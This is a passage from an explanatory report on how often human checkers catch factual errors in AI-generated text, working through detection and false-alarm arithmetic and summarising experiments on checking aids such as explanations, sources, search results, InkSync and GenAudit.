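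Under the earlier scoring, an exact claim with a 50% chance of being true has an expected score of −0.5. If a hedge makes readers rely on the claim about half as often, whether it is true or false, the expected score rises to about −0.25, which is better than leaving the claim unchanged but worse than deleting it. A hedge can turn a loss into a gain only if it reduces reliance on false claims more than on true ones, which requires the editor or the reader to have some way to tell them apart.

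The second row of the table supports being exact. The original messages often repeated the person's vague wording, and participants accepted wrong moves as readily as correct ones. When the message described the piece precisely, participants could compare the description with the instruction, and they noticed more of the errors. The same is probably true of factual text. A reader can look up "Leominster" and find that it is wrong, but has much less to check if the text says only "Massachusetts".

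Vague wording also hides the reason for the vagueness. Readers of "in the 2000s" cannot tell whether the writer doubted the year or thought it unimportant. The forum post *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* describes a similar problem with numerical forecasts, where a round figure such as 10% may or may not be an approximation. It recommends giving the precise figure and stating separately how firm it is.

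An editor can do this by naming what is in doubt. "Sources give different years for his induction" casts doubt on the year but states the induction as fact. An editor who could not reach the Hall's website would have to say that Featherstone's induction itself was in doubt, or leave it out.

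## How many errors human checkers catch

An editor can soften or delete a claim only after noticing that something may be wrong with it. How much checking improves a text depends partly on the checker's skill and partly on how many errors the text contains.

### What a detection rate means in practice

Suppose a text contains 40 claims, 4 of them wrong, and a checker flags 60% of wrong claims (the detection rate) and 10% of correct ones (the false-alarm rate). On average, the checker flags 2.4 of the 4 wrong claims and 3.6 of the 36 correct ones. Deleting everything flagged would therefore remove more correct claims than wrong ones and still leave 1.6 errors in the text.

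The shortened text is still more accurate, with 1.6 errors in the remaining 34 claims, or under 5%, compared with 10% before. But readers lose 3.6 true claims. Under the earlier scoring, where a true exact claim earns 3 points and a false one loses 4, deleting the false claims gains 9.6 points and deleting the true ones loses 10.8, so the text would have scored slightly higher if the checker had left it alone.

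Looking up the flagged claims is a much better use of the flags. At the pace of HalluHard's student checkers, six claims take half an hour. If the lookups give the right answers, the editor corrects 2.4 errors and keeps every true claim, but the 1.6 errors that the checker did not flag remain.

The table shows how the same checker would do with fewer or more errors in the text.

| Wrong claims in 40 | Wrong claims flagged | Correct claims flagged | Errors left | Share of flags that are right |
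|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 0.4 | 13% |
| 4 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 40% |
| 8 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 60% |

If one claim in 40 is wrong, deleting everything flagged removes 6.5 true claims for every false one, even though the checker is as skilled as before. Let *p* be the share of claims that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. More than half the flags are right when *dp* is larger than *f*(1 − *p*), or equivalently when *p* is above *f*/(*d* + *f*). For this checker the threshold is 0.1/0.7, or about 14%.

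The error rate in AI text can be above or below that level. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), professional annotators checked 1,913 claims from 11 models' answers to questions in Japanese. They found 13.1% of the claims false and could not settle another 29.2%. Among the claims they judged either true or false, 21% were false. The questions came from misleading information on social media, so errors were probably more common than in everyday use. But in Saeed and Razniewski's encyclopedia, Wikipedia refuted only 1.2% of GPT-5-mini's claims. If that were the true error rate, the checker would flag nearly 14 correct claims for every wrong one.

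A checker who detects 60% of errors will also rarely catch every error in a text. If the chance of catching each error is independent of the others, the checker will catch all four only 13% of the time. A second checker with the same rates, working independently, would raise the combined detection rate to 84%, but also the false-alarm rate to 19%. Together they would flag, on average, 3.4 wrong claims and 6.8 correct ones.

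### Experiments with known errors

To measure a detection rate, researchers need to know where the errors are, so they often plant them. In the experiments described here, no tool or highlighting pointed participants to the errors.

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors correct errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, 20 primary-care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area went through 18 messages, each with a draft reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, either false statements or harmful omissions. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it, and Biro and colleagues checked whether the edits had removed the errors.

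On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one of the 20 addressed all four. At least 13 physicians missed each faulty draft, so one unusually difficult draft does not explain the result.

A physician who noticed an error but left it in would also count as having missed it. PcMED Project mentions no time limit and gives no count of correct statements that the physicians changed, so there is no false-alarm rate to go with the 33%. Of the physicians, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

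Specialists who had hours to check did better but still missed many errors. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked doctoral students to check long research reports that AI systems had written after searching the web. Each student had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the relevant field. The students wrote the research questions, and each chose the three reports they felt most confident about verifying. The test set has 15 reports, which implies that there were only five students.

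Huang and colleagues hid 143 claims, whose answers they already knew, among the 621 in that set. Twenty-three were correct, and 120 contained planted errors modelled on the mistakes of real systems. In one, they swapped two citations, so that each paper was credited with the other's finding about antibiotic resistance in soil. In another, they changed a rate of one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. In a third, the original sentence listed persistence as one of several factors that went with better listening scores in language learners, and they changed it to the primary factor. Most readers would have to open the cited papers to notice any of these errors.

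The students knew that the claims included hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. They also reported high confidence, but judged only 87 of the 143 test claims correctly (60.8%). Of those claims, 120 were errors and 23 were correct, so the students caught between 53% and 73% of the errors. They caught 64 errors if they judged all 23 correct claims correctly, and 87 if they misjudged all 23.

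Someone who marked every test claim as unsupported would have scored 84%, because so many of the claims were wrong. The students had no way of knowing that.

They could stop and resume whenever they liked. The annotation took just over 400 expert-hours, and the first, unaided round used about 65% of the experts' time on the test set. Even if all 400 hours had gone on these 621 claims, the first round would have averaged only about 25 minutes per claim. Huang and colleagues found in a pilot that a difficult claim can take hours, so some of the students' errors may come from stopping too early.

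Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) ran a small experiment with three non-expert annotators, reported in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write two long answers to each question, then put factual errors into one of them. The annotators said which answer was better or declared a tie. They declared a tie 18% of the time and picked the unaltered answer in 77% of the remaining cases.

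Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so 77% overstates how often annotators noticed the errors. If those who noticed nothing chose at random, annotators spotted the errors in about 54% of the pairs they decided, or 44% of all pairs. This estimate is rough, because an annotator who noticed nothing may have preferred the better-written answer. The false-alarm rate is also unknown, because annotators didn't have to mark individual claims.

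Checkers did best in an experiment that required almost no outside knowledge. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people a picture for six seconds, removed it, and then showed a sentence about it one word at a time, for three-quarters of a second per word. The participants decided whether the sentence matched the picture. A small AI model had written all 120 sentences, and half contained an error that the model had made on its own.

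On average, participants judged 84% of the sentences correctly. They recognised 86% to 91% of the errors, depending on whether the model got an object, one of its attributes or a relation wrong. Half the sentences were correct, so the overall score means that participants wrongly rejected about 18% to 22% of the correct sentences.

| Checkers | What they checked | Errors caught | Correct items rejected | Time |
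|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 physicians | 18 draft messages, 4 with errors | 33% | – | – |
| About 5 doctoral students | 143 test claims, 120 with errors | 53–73% | – | At their own pace |
| 3 lay annotators | Pairs of long answers, one altered | Perhaps 44% | – | – |
| 27 volunteers | 120 sentences about pictures, 60 with errors | 86–91% | 18–22% | 6 seconds per picture, 0.75 per word |

A dash means that there is no figure or that the measure does not apply.

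These rates differ too much to average. The volunteers had seen all the evidence seconds earlier and only had to judge sentences. The physicians also had messages to answer, and the students had to find their own evidence in the scientific literature. Someone checking a summary against a short document they have just read is closer to the volunteers' position, and someone checking an unfamiliar report has a harder task than the students did.

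A checker with a high detection rate can also be wrong in most of their flags. In the text with 4 errors among 40 claims, someone with a detection rate of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 20% would catch 3.5 errors but flag 7.2 correct claims. Only a third of their flags would be right, compared with 40% for the checker with the lower detection rate.

### When the human reference answers are wrong

A detection rate is the share of known errors that checkers catch, so its accuracy depends on the list of known errors. Experimenters know which errors they planted, but they usually rely on human annotators to identify any others, and annotators make mistakes too.

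In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues published SAFE, the automatic checker that reads search-engine snippets. Findeis and colleagues note that SAFE's developers found it sometimes outperformed non-expert human annotators, so when the software and a person disagreed, the person could be wrong.

SAFE also made mistakes. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) gives examples and describes a newer method that agreed with human annotators more often than SAFE did. SAFE accepted a claim that the film *City of God* had received 50 Academy Award nominations. It marked as unsupported a claim that the actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays, although several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page support it.

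Researchers have used newer software to find errors in collections that had served as reference answers. Huang and colleagues ran their own checker on 200 claims from Factcheck-Bench, the collection in which Wang and colleagues' editors corrected ChatGPT's answers. The checker's verdict differed from the human label on 36 claims. After inspecting these, they concluded that 32 of the differences probably came from a faulty label or an ambiguous claim rather than a software error. For example, the original annotators had marked as false the claim that computing with an abacus does not need large amounts of energy. Some of the 159 claims that the annotators judged false are therefore probably true.

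The result was similar for ExpertQA, in which specialists had rated sentences from model answers to their own questions. Huang and colleagues asked other experts to judge 30 disputed sentences without seeing the original label or the software's verdict. They agreed with the software on 28. One sentence defined an in-memory database as one that keeps nothing on disk. It was originally labelled "correct", but many in-memory databases do save data to disk.

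Huang and colleagues had an interest in showing that their software was right, and for Factcheck-Bench they judged the disputes themselves. They also looked only at claims on which the software and the original annotators disagreed, so they would have missed any mistake that both made. The evidence from SciFact, a set of scientific claims, was more mixed. Of 29 disputes, 12 involved evidence that did not support the human label. Experts could settle 10 of the other 17, and preferred the software's reading in 4 of those 10.

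When errors are rare, a few wrong labels can make a checker's detection rate look much lower than it is. Suppose that 20 of 200 claims are wrong and that annotators label all of these correctly, but also mark 9 of the 180 correct claims as wrong. The reference list then contains 29 "errors". A perfect checker would flag only the 20 real ones, so its measured detection rate would be 69%.

Annotators agree well with each other when they already have the relevant evidence. Niwa and colleagues had two more people relabel 50 of their claims, giving them the passage that had settled each claim the first time, and both agreed with the original verdict on 94%. This measures how consistently people read evidence, but not whether they would have found it.

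The original annotators clearly had trouble finding evidence. If one of the three found evidence for or against a claim and the other two found none, Niwa and colleagues kept the verdict that had evidence. This rule is sensible, but it lets one person who misread a page decide the label. Even this level of care cost about $7.50 per claim, so checking the 40 claims in the example above would cost $300.

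Agreement between annotators can also be misleading, because both may miss the same error or one may defer to the other. In Huang and colleagues' pilot, second annotators from a slightly different field often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the answers more accurate.

Adding annotators helps most when their mistakes are random slips. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical study of human labelling, attributes some errors to ambiguous items that confuse everyone, and other disagreements to lasting differences between annotators. Adding annotators would not necessarily fix either problem. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports that crowd workers who marked errors in generated text varied in quality even after passing a qualification task, so screening annotators is not a complete solution either.

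### Why checkers miss errors

Researchers have proposed several reasons why people overlook errors in AI text. They have tested some of these on AI text, while others come mainly from research on other tasks.

Readers have little reason to stop at a well-written error. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 68% of respondents had experienced hallucinations, and 58% of those people said poor content was the main sign. Someone who relies on that sign will miss errors in text that reads well.

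Blanchard and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Reber and Schwarz on the idea that statements seem truer when they are easy to process. Later studies tested related effects in AI text. Zhu and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which AI content was especially likely to mislead people when it was fluent and sounded professional. Findeis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hosking and colleagues, which found that how assertive an answer sounded affected how many factual errors people thought it contained. Style therefore has the most direct support of the causes discussed here.

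In their own experiment, Zhu and colleagues recorded volunteers' brain activity with electrodes on the scalp. Wrong words produced a stronger response than correct words, starting about a tenth of a second after the word appeared, but only when the volunteers went on to recognise the error. This suggests that people often miss an error because it never catches their attention, not because they consider it and decide it is fine. But the experiment did not compare fluent sentences with clumsy ones, and a volunteer who misremembered the picture might well show the same pattern.

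The best evidence that gaps in knowledge hide errors in AI text comes from Huang and colleagues' pilot, where people checked text more slowly and less accurately when it was even slightly outside their field. For instance, a specialist in training language models by trial and error struggled with a report on models that look up documents, although both subjects belong to the same research area. The team noticed this during preparation and did not run a controlled comparison.

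Even in their own fields, the doctoral students missed at least a quarter of the planted errors. Huang and colleagues chose students partly because, in earlier trials, more senior researchers had often paid less attention to fine details, despite their broader knowledge. Someone who knows a subject well may recognize that a finding is plausible without knowing which of two papers reported it.

**Fatigue.** Huang and colleagues also saw their pilot annotators concentrate well on the first several claims and then do worse as a long session went on, but they did not measure the decline. In research on news, *Industrialized Deception* (2026) reports that people's ability to detect fake items fell by 10.2 percentage points with sustained exposure. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), which draws on 2,318 judgments collected with the same online platform, also reports that fatigue limited detection.

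The participants in that research judged whole news texts and did not compare individual claims with sources. If claim checkers tired to the same degree, a detection rate of 60% would fall to about 50%, and the text with four errors would still contain 2.0 of them instead of 1.6. Until someone measures this, it makes sense to check the most important claims first and to split a long text over several sessions.

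**Rarity.** In luggage screening and other visual searches, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A reader who has found 30 correct claims in a row may similarly stop expecting an error. The arithmetic above leaves out this effect because it assumes the same detection rate however few errors there are. If the rate fell from 60% to 40% for a text with a single error, the reader would miss that error more often than not.

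The evidence for this explanation comes from outside AI text, and none of the experiments in the table varied the number of errors to test it. The groups that saw errors more often did catch a larger share of them, but the groups also had different tasks, evidence and amounts of time, so this pattern is almost no evidence about the effect of rarity. Errors were present in 22% of the physicians' drafts and half of the volunteers' sentences, and the volunteers caught far more of them. The doctoral students' detection rate was in between, and about 41% of all the claims they checked were unsupported, counting those with planted errors.

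People trying to finish a task may never consider whether a statement is true. Blanchard and colleagues cite Clare and Levine's deception research, which found that people seldom judge whether others are telling the truth unless something prompts them to. This could explain much of the gap between the physicians, who had replies to send, and the volunteers, whose only job was to look for mismatches, but none of the experiments here gave the same text to both kinds of reader.

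*Industrialized Deception* reports that greater suspicion did not make people more accurate, and that people familiar with fake news were more suspicious but hardly any better at detecting it. A suspicious reader may flag more claims, whether right or wrong. If suspicion raised both of the example checker's rates by 20 points, they would catch 3.2 of the 4 errors but also flag 10.8 correct claims instead of 3.6. Researchers need to record both rates to tell whether readers have become better at spotting errors or only more suspicious. A 2025 quiz experiment by Pak and colleagues, listed in Blanchard and colleagues' review, measured the two separately to study the effect of a chatbot's politeness.

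### What planted errors cannot show

An experimenter who plants errors decides how hard they are to find. A swap of two citations is subtle, while a dose ten times too high might stand out at once. A detection rate of 33% or 60% therefore describes the particular errors planted, and readers can't tell from the rate alone whether a model's own mistakes would be easier or harder to spot.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than errors a model makes itself. The text around a planted error was written to fit the correct version, so a later sentence may contradict the error. When a model makes its own mistake, the rest of the text is often consistent with it. But experimenters tend to avoid planting errors that everyone would catch, because these reveal little about the participants, while real AI text may contain some obvious errors.

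Experimenters also choose how common the errors are. In the doctoral students' test claims, wrong statements outnumbered correct ones by about five to one, which is useful for measuring detection but far from the proportions in most AI text. To judge how much to trust the errors they flag, readers have to combine an experiment's detection rate with an estimate of how many errors their own text contains.

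AI text can contain errors besides the ones researchers plant in it. In Huang and colleagues' set, 27% of the claims without planted errors were also unsupported. Scoring that overlooks these errors can make good checkers look bad. For example, an annotator in Findeis and colleagues' experiment may have rejected the unaltered answer because GPT-4o mini had made a serious mistake in it, but the scoring would count that choice as wrong.

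Studying natural errors avoids some of these problems but creates another, because somebody has to find the errors first. Zhu and colleagues went through their model's descriptions by hand and picked sentences that clearly contained a hallucination, so their volunteers' high detection rate applies to errors that the researchers could recognise. In long factual text, even specialists miss many errors. The errors they miss are likely to be the hardest to find, so a detection rate measured without them is likely to be too high.

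## What checking aids change

Software can help a checker by finding evidence, explaining why an answer is right or marking words that may be wrong. All of these save effort, but an aid can also make people miss errors they would have caught alone. A test of an aid should therefore compare how many errors people catch, and how many correct claims they reject, with and without it.

### Passages or explanations

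Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, compared three kinds of help on the same task. They asked 162 American adults to check details that a language model had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. For each article, the model had given the study's location, the technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions, so each person had 15 answers to judge.

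The model's original answers were all correct. The team had the same model write plausible wrong ones and mixed them in so that about 30% of the answers were wrong. For an article about research on the capercaillie, a large grouse, the correct main finding was that feeding the bird's predators had cut nest predation from 53% to 22%. The wrong answer gave a 35% rise in breeding success instead.

Each participant got one kind of help, with 54 people in each group:

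- the full article as a PDF, which they could search
- the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, without the rest of the article
- an explanation written by a language model

The instructions said that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, the same model wrote the answers and the explanations, and it was prompted to justify the answer it was given. When an answer was wrong, the model sometimes explained why instead of justifying it, and the team kept those explanations.

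| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance. Based on the first two rows alone, explanations look worthwhile, because they cut the time by almost half and lower accuracy by at most a few points.

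But someone who accepted every answer would have been 70% accurate without catching a single error. To see what the groups caught, we can work backwards from the averages. Let *d* be the detection rate and *k* the share of correct answers that people accepted. With 30% of answers wrong, accuracy is 0.7*k* + 0.3*d*, and the share accepted is 0.7*k* + 0.3(1 − *d*). Subtracting one from the other removes *k* and gives:

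*d* = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6

For the full article, this is (0.857 − 0.715 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 74%.

| Estimated from the averages | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Correct answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

These percentages are calculated on the assumption that exactly 30% of the answers in every group were wrong, and Irons and colleagues do not report them. Their own chart of accuracy on wrong answers supports the main finding that the explanation group did significantly worse than both other groups. They call the passages comparable to the full article, so the gap between 74% and 81% is not good evidence that passages are better.

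The explanation group kept its overall accuracy up by rejecting almost no correct answers. If the text had fewer errors, overall accuracy would make explanations look even better. The next table applies the same rates to the earlier example of 40 claims with 4 errors.

| | Errors caught | Correct claims rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 2.9 | 3.3 | 89% |
| Three passages | 3.2 | 5.7 | 84% |
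| Model's explanation | 1.6 | 0.7 | 92% |

The group that missed most of the errors would now have the highest accuracy, and for some purposes that advantage is real. If a true claim adds 3 points and a false one subtracts 4, an editor who deletes every rejected claim without checking it further gains 4.4 points with explanations and 1.9 with the full article, but loses 4.2 with the passages. The full article does better than the explanations once a false claim subtracts more than about 6 points. If the editor looks up the rejected claims instead, catching more errors justifies the extra lookups.

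These results describe people who looked at the evidence. Irons and colleagues left out a participant's answers for an article if someone in the PDF group never opened the PDF, or if someone in the other groups opened the help for fewer than four of the article's five answers. They also left out articles finished in under 30 seconds, and replaced anyone who lost two or more articles this way. Outside an experiment, many people would never have opened the PDF, as the Pew browsing records suggest. An explanation from a chatbot usually needs no click, so more people would read it.

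The differences between the groups also depended on the kind of answer. For locations and technologies, the groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people given the full article judged clearly better than those given explanations, and those given passages fell in between. This comparison was exploratory, but a plausible reason is that an article may mention an animal's threats in several places, so three paragraphs can easily leave one out. Irons and colleagues suggest that people with too little evidence to confirm an answer preferred to reject it, which would explain why the passage group raised the most false alarms.

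Asking people whether they trusted the explanations would not have revealed the problem. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their trust in the explanations at 5.7, the same as the other group's trust in the PDF. But they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more than the PDF group did (5.4 compared with 4.1), perhaps because they had found so little wrong with the AI's answers.

The participants were members of the public with no stake in the data. Irons and colleagues expect that professional data curators might be less ready to accept an explanation.

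### Answers that come with explanations and sources

Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked, and many add links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of both in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 American adults eight questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came alone, while others came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links or both.

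Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. The wrong answer therefore often seemed more plausible than the right one, and people who saw only Theta's answer rejected correct answers more often than wrong ones.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
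| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |

Explanations made people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Sources made them reject more wrong answers and fewer correct ones.

Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the improvement in catching errors, but it also reduced false alarms. At the rates in the table, sources alone lead to more correct answers overall only if more than about 43% of the assistant's answers are wrong. A designer who measured only overall accuracy would therefore keep the explanations for any reasonably good assistant, even though users would miss more of its errors.

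Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked in all four of the tasks that offered links. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not click. The people who clicked may simply have been more careful. Most of them still got the answer wrong, although Kim and colleagues had found the sources real, relevant and mostly accurate.

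Being watched seems to make people click more. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues had 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT, and the clicking rate was 63.8%, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answers. Theta answered yes to the question about Brazil, but its explanation put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People rejected 30.3% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and accepted the rest, while they rejected 16.7% of those with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, and people may have rejected more of those answers because the questions were easier.

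### Search results beside the answer

Some aids put the evidence on the same screen, so readers don't have to open a link. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Catch Me if You Search* with 560 American adults. Each person rated nine answers from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"). Three answers were accurate, three had a minor error and three a major one. For example, a minor error about swallowing gum was that it often blocks the intestines, and a major one was that it tickles the organs and causes a sudden urge to tell jokes.

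One group saw only the answers, while another also saw the top three Google results for each question. A third group had to run the search themselves, using a ready-made query they could change, and upload a screenshot of the results.

| Average rating | Accurate answers | Minor errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
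| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Search results lowered people's ratings of false answers by about the same amount whether people searched themselves or were given the results. Without results, people rated accurate answers 0.32 points above those with minor errors. The gap grew to 0.62 points when they were given results and 0.74 when they ran their own search.

Nahar and colleagues asked people to rate answers, not to accept or reject them, so these ratings don't measure how often people detected errors. The average rating for answers with minor errors stayed above the middle of the scale in every group, so many people probably still believed those answers, even though about 91% of the search results contained a correct answer.

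Only people who had searched for themselves gave higher ratings to accurate answers. Their search results were no better than the supplied ones, so Nahar and colleagues suspect that people discount evidence an AI system gives to support its own answer. The effect was small. Everyone in that group had to search, so an optional search button would probably help fewer people.

Seeing search results also made people rate the language model lower overall, at about 3.3 out of 5 compared with 3.55 without them. A company that shows users evidence against its chatbot's answers may therefore leave them less satisfied, even if they are better informed.

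### Highlights and warnings

An aid can also point to doubtful text and leave the checking to the reader. Kim and colleagues report mixed results from earlier research on highlighting uncertain parts of an answer or adding phrases of doubt. Some kinds of signal helped people rely on the right answers, while others did not. Irons and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" lowered trust and made users more accurate. But in the more recent puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, hedges that followed the model's own uncertainty did about as much harm as good.

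A likely reason for the difference is how well the signal matches the errors. Suppose a text makes 40 claims, 4 of them wrong, and a program highlights 8 claims. If the highlights include 3 of the errors, a reader who checks only the highlighted claims can correct most of the errors with a fifth of the work. If they include only 1, the reader does the same work and leaves 3 errors in text that now looks safe.

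Comparing a model's answers with each other might produce useful highlights. In the Gemini 2.5 Flash biographies that Bouchard and colleagues tested, highlighting the less-supported half of the claims would have marked about 82% of the false ones. But readers could still ignore the highlights or misjudge the claims.

A general warning, such as a notice that a chatbot can make mistakes, doesn't show which claims to check. It can help only by making people read more carefully, and it may just make them more suspicious of everything. Nahar and colleagues report that in their 2024 study, warnings helped people distinguish hallucinations from accurate content. So warnings may help, but readers have little reason to notice one on a wrong answer if it appears on every answer.

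### InkSync: warn, verify, audit

A more selective warning appears in InkSync, an experimental text editor that Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Chat*, built around GPT-4. The editor handles new information in four steps:

1. The author asks for a change in a chat window, and the model's suggested edits appear in the document, where the author can accept or dismiss each one.
2. The model labels every edit according to whether it adds information. If it does, the author sees a warning that the information is unverified.
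3. The author can click "Verify" to get a list of search queries. Clicking a query opens it in Google, and the author can then mark the edit as verified, incorrect or not sure.
4. A separate audit view highlights all the AI-generated text that remains in the document, with new information in yellow, so that the author or someone else can check it again.

To issue the warning, the model only has to detect that information is new, which is much easier than checking whether it is true. Laban and colleagues labelled 200 edits by hand, and their labels matched the model's on 97.5% of them. But the warning also appears on accurate additions.

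Thirty-five professionals tested the editor by tailoring travel agency emails to customers, with five minutes for each email. To ensure there were errors to find, the researchers alternated between GPT-4's usual instructions and instructions to introduce subtle mistakes. About half the suggested edits were inaccurate.

Participants kept 43.5% of the inaccurate edits out of their emails when they had the warning and the Verify button, compared with 23.4% when they had neither. With both aids, they still accepted an average of 1.7 inaccurate edits per email, mainly because they verified only two of about six suggestions. Each check took an average of 44 seconds.

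The audit caught many of the remaining errors. With the warning, the Verify button and then an audit of the email, people prevented or detected 73% of the inaccurate edits. The audit took up to five more minutes for a short email, so some of this improvement came from extra work as well as better software.

Participants apparently first did the task without help, so practice may explain part of the gain. Laban and colleagues compare how many inaccurate edits people kept out, but not how many accurate ones they rejected.

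### GenAudit: evidence with suggested edits

Krishna, Ramprasad and colleagues (2024), in *GENAUDIT*, describe a tool for checking text against a document, such as a summary against the article it summarises. Unlike InkSync, it proposes specific corrections:

1. The document and the AI-generated text appear side by side, and the user clicks a sentence to check it.
2. A language model reads the document, with its sentences numbered, and the sentence to be checked.
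3. The model lists the document sentences that contain relevant evidence, then rewrites the sentence without the unsupported parts.
4. The tool compares the two versions. It marks the words to remove in red and any replacements in green, and links the sentence to the evidence.
5. The user accepts or rejects each edit.

This approach can delete a wrong detail instead of correcting it, as an example from the model's training data shows. A summary lists *Blue Story* (2018) and *The Old Guard* (2020) among the actor Micheal Ward's films. The document dates *Blue Story* to 2019, but the revised sentence reads only "His films include 'Blue Story'", so the reader doesn't get the correct year.

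Krishna and colleagues tested the tool on eight language models' summaries of news articles, doctor-patient conversations and Reddit posts. About 4% of the words were wrong. The tool marked 40% of these, and 95% of the words it marked really were wrong. People accepted 78% of its replacements. The evidence it showed was enough to judge 86% of sentences.

The tool made few false suggestions but missed most of the errors. A more sensitive setting raised the share of wrong words it found from 40% to 60%, but only 40% of the words it marked were wrong. In a 1,000-word text with 40 wrong words, the less sensitive setting would mark about 17 words, 16 of them wrong. The more sensitive setting would mark about 60 words, of which 24 would be wrong and 36 correct.

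Krishna and colleagues then tested whether the tool helped people. They injected errors into summaries of news articles and gave users three minutes to check each one. Users found 62.2% of the errors without the tool and 79.4% with it. The improvement is substantial, but the study had only four users, the best of 23 candidates in a qualifying test. Less capable checkers might benefit more from the tool because they miss more errors without it, or they might accept more bad suggestions. The result also doesn't show how often users marked correct text as wrong.

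### What has followed these tools

InkSync and GenAudit date from a period when GPT-4 was among the best models, so their error rates are weak evidence of what the same designs could do now. Later tools can check text against the whole web. *FACTS & EVIDENCE* (Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) describes one that splits a text into claims and adds any missing context, such as replacing "this treatment" with the treatment's name. The tool then searches the web for passages relevant to each claim, and a language model assesses whether each passage supports it. The user sees the passages, the model's reasons and a credibility score, which is the share of passages that support the claims.

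Users can exclude types of source, such as blogs, and the score changes to match. This lets them see whether a claim depends on weak evidence, but also remove evidence they dislike. A low score may also mean only that the tool searched poorly. When Boonsanong and colleagues examined 30 of the tool's mistakes, they traced 53% to finding the wrong evidence, 27% to faulty claims and 20% to the model's judgement. In one case, the tool found a passage about types of black tea for a text about a herbal remedy called Java tea.

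Boonsanong and colleagues found that the tool identified incorrect sentences much better than the older methods they compared it with. They evaluated its verdicts against human labels, so the results don't show whether readers catch more errors when using it.

### Does help with deciding replace judgement?

The results differ greatly between aids. Each row of this table compares people within one experiment. The starting points differ because the experiments used different tasks and errors. The figures for Irons and colleagues are the estimates worked out earlier.

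| Change in the help people got | Errors caught before | Errors caught after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages instead of the full article (Irons and colleagues) | 74% | 81% |
| Explanation instead of the full article (Irons and colleagues) | 74% | 40% |
| Explanation added to an answer (Kim and colleagues) | 22% | 17% |
| Sources added to an answer (Kim and colleagues) | 22% | 32% |
| Warnings and search queries (Laban and colleagues) | 23% | 44% |
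| Evidence and suggested edits (Krishna and colleagues) | 62% | 79% |

Irons and colleagues draw on research about automation to explain their results. Software that collects information often helps people, because they still have to judge the information themselves. Software that recommends a decision can make them less attentive and less able to notice when the recommendation is wrong. The passages in their experiment only collected information, while the explanations also recommended a verdict.

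Most of the table fits this account. People caught more errors when they had sources or search queries to judge. Nahar and colleagues' findings fit too, since search results lowered people's ratings of false answers even when they hadn't done the searching themselves.

GenAudit is harder to explain this way, because it recommends a decision down to the exact words to change, yet its users found more errors. They seem to have kept looking for errors themselves. In the earlier evaluation, the tool marked 55% of the wrong words in summaries of news articles. If users had relied on its marks alone, they would have found roughly that share of the errors, but they found 79%. If they had checked as well as they did without the tool and added whatever it found, they would have caught about 83%, assuming that they and the tool missed errors independently. The actual 79% is close to that, although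 the tool may have done better or worse on the injected errors.

One possible reply is that GenAudit shows evidence next to its suggestions, so users can judge them, and that its four users had shown they were good at checking. A simpler difference is that Krishna and colleagues trained their model to find errors, while Irons and colleagues told theirs to justify the answer, whether it was right or wrong. Kim and colleagues wrote similar prompts for Theta's explanations. People in both experiments therefore often read a defence of a wrong answer, and the low detection rates may show mainly that bad advice is persuasive.

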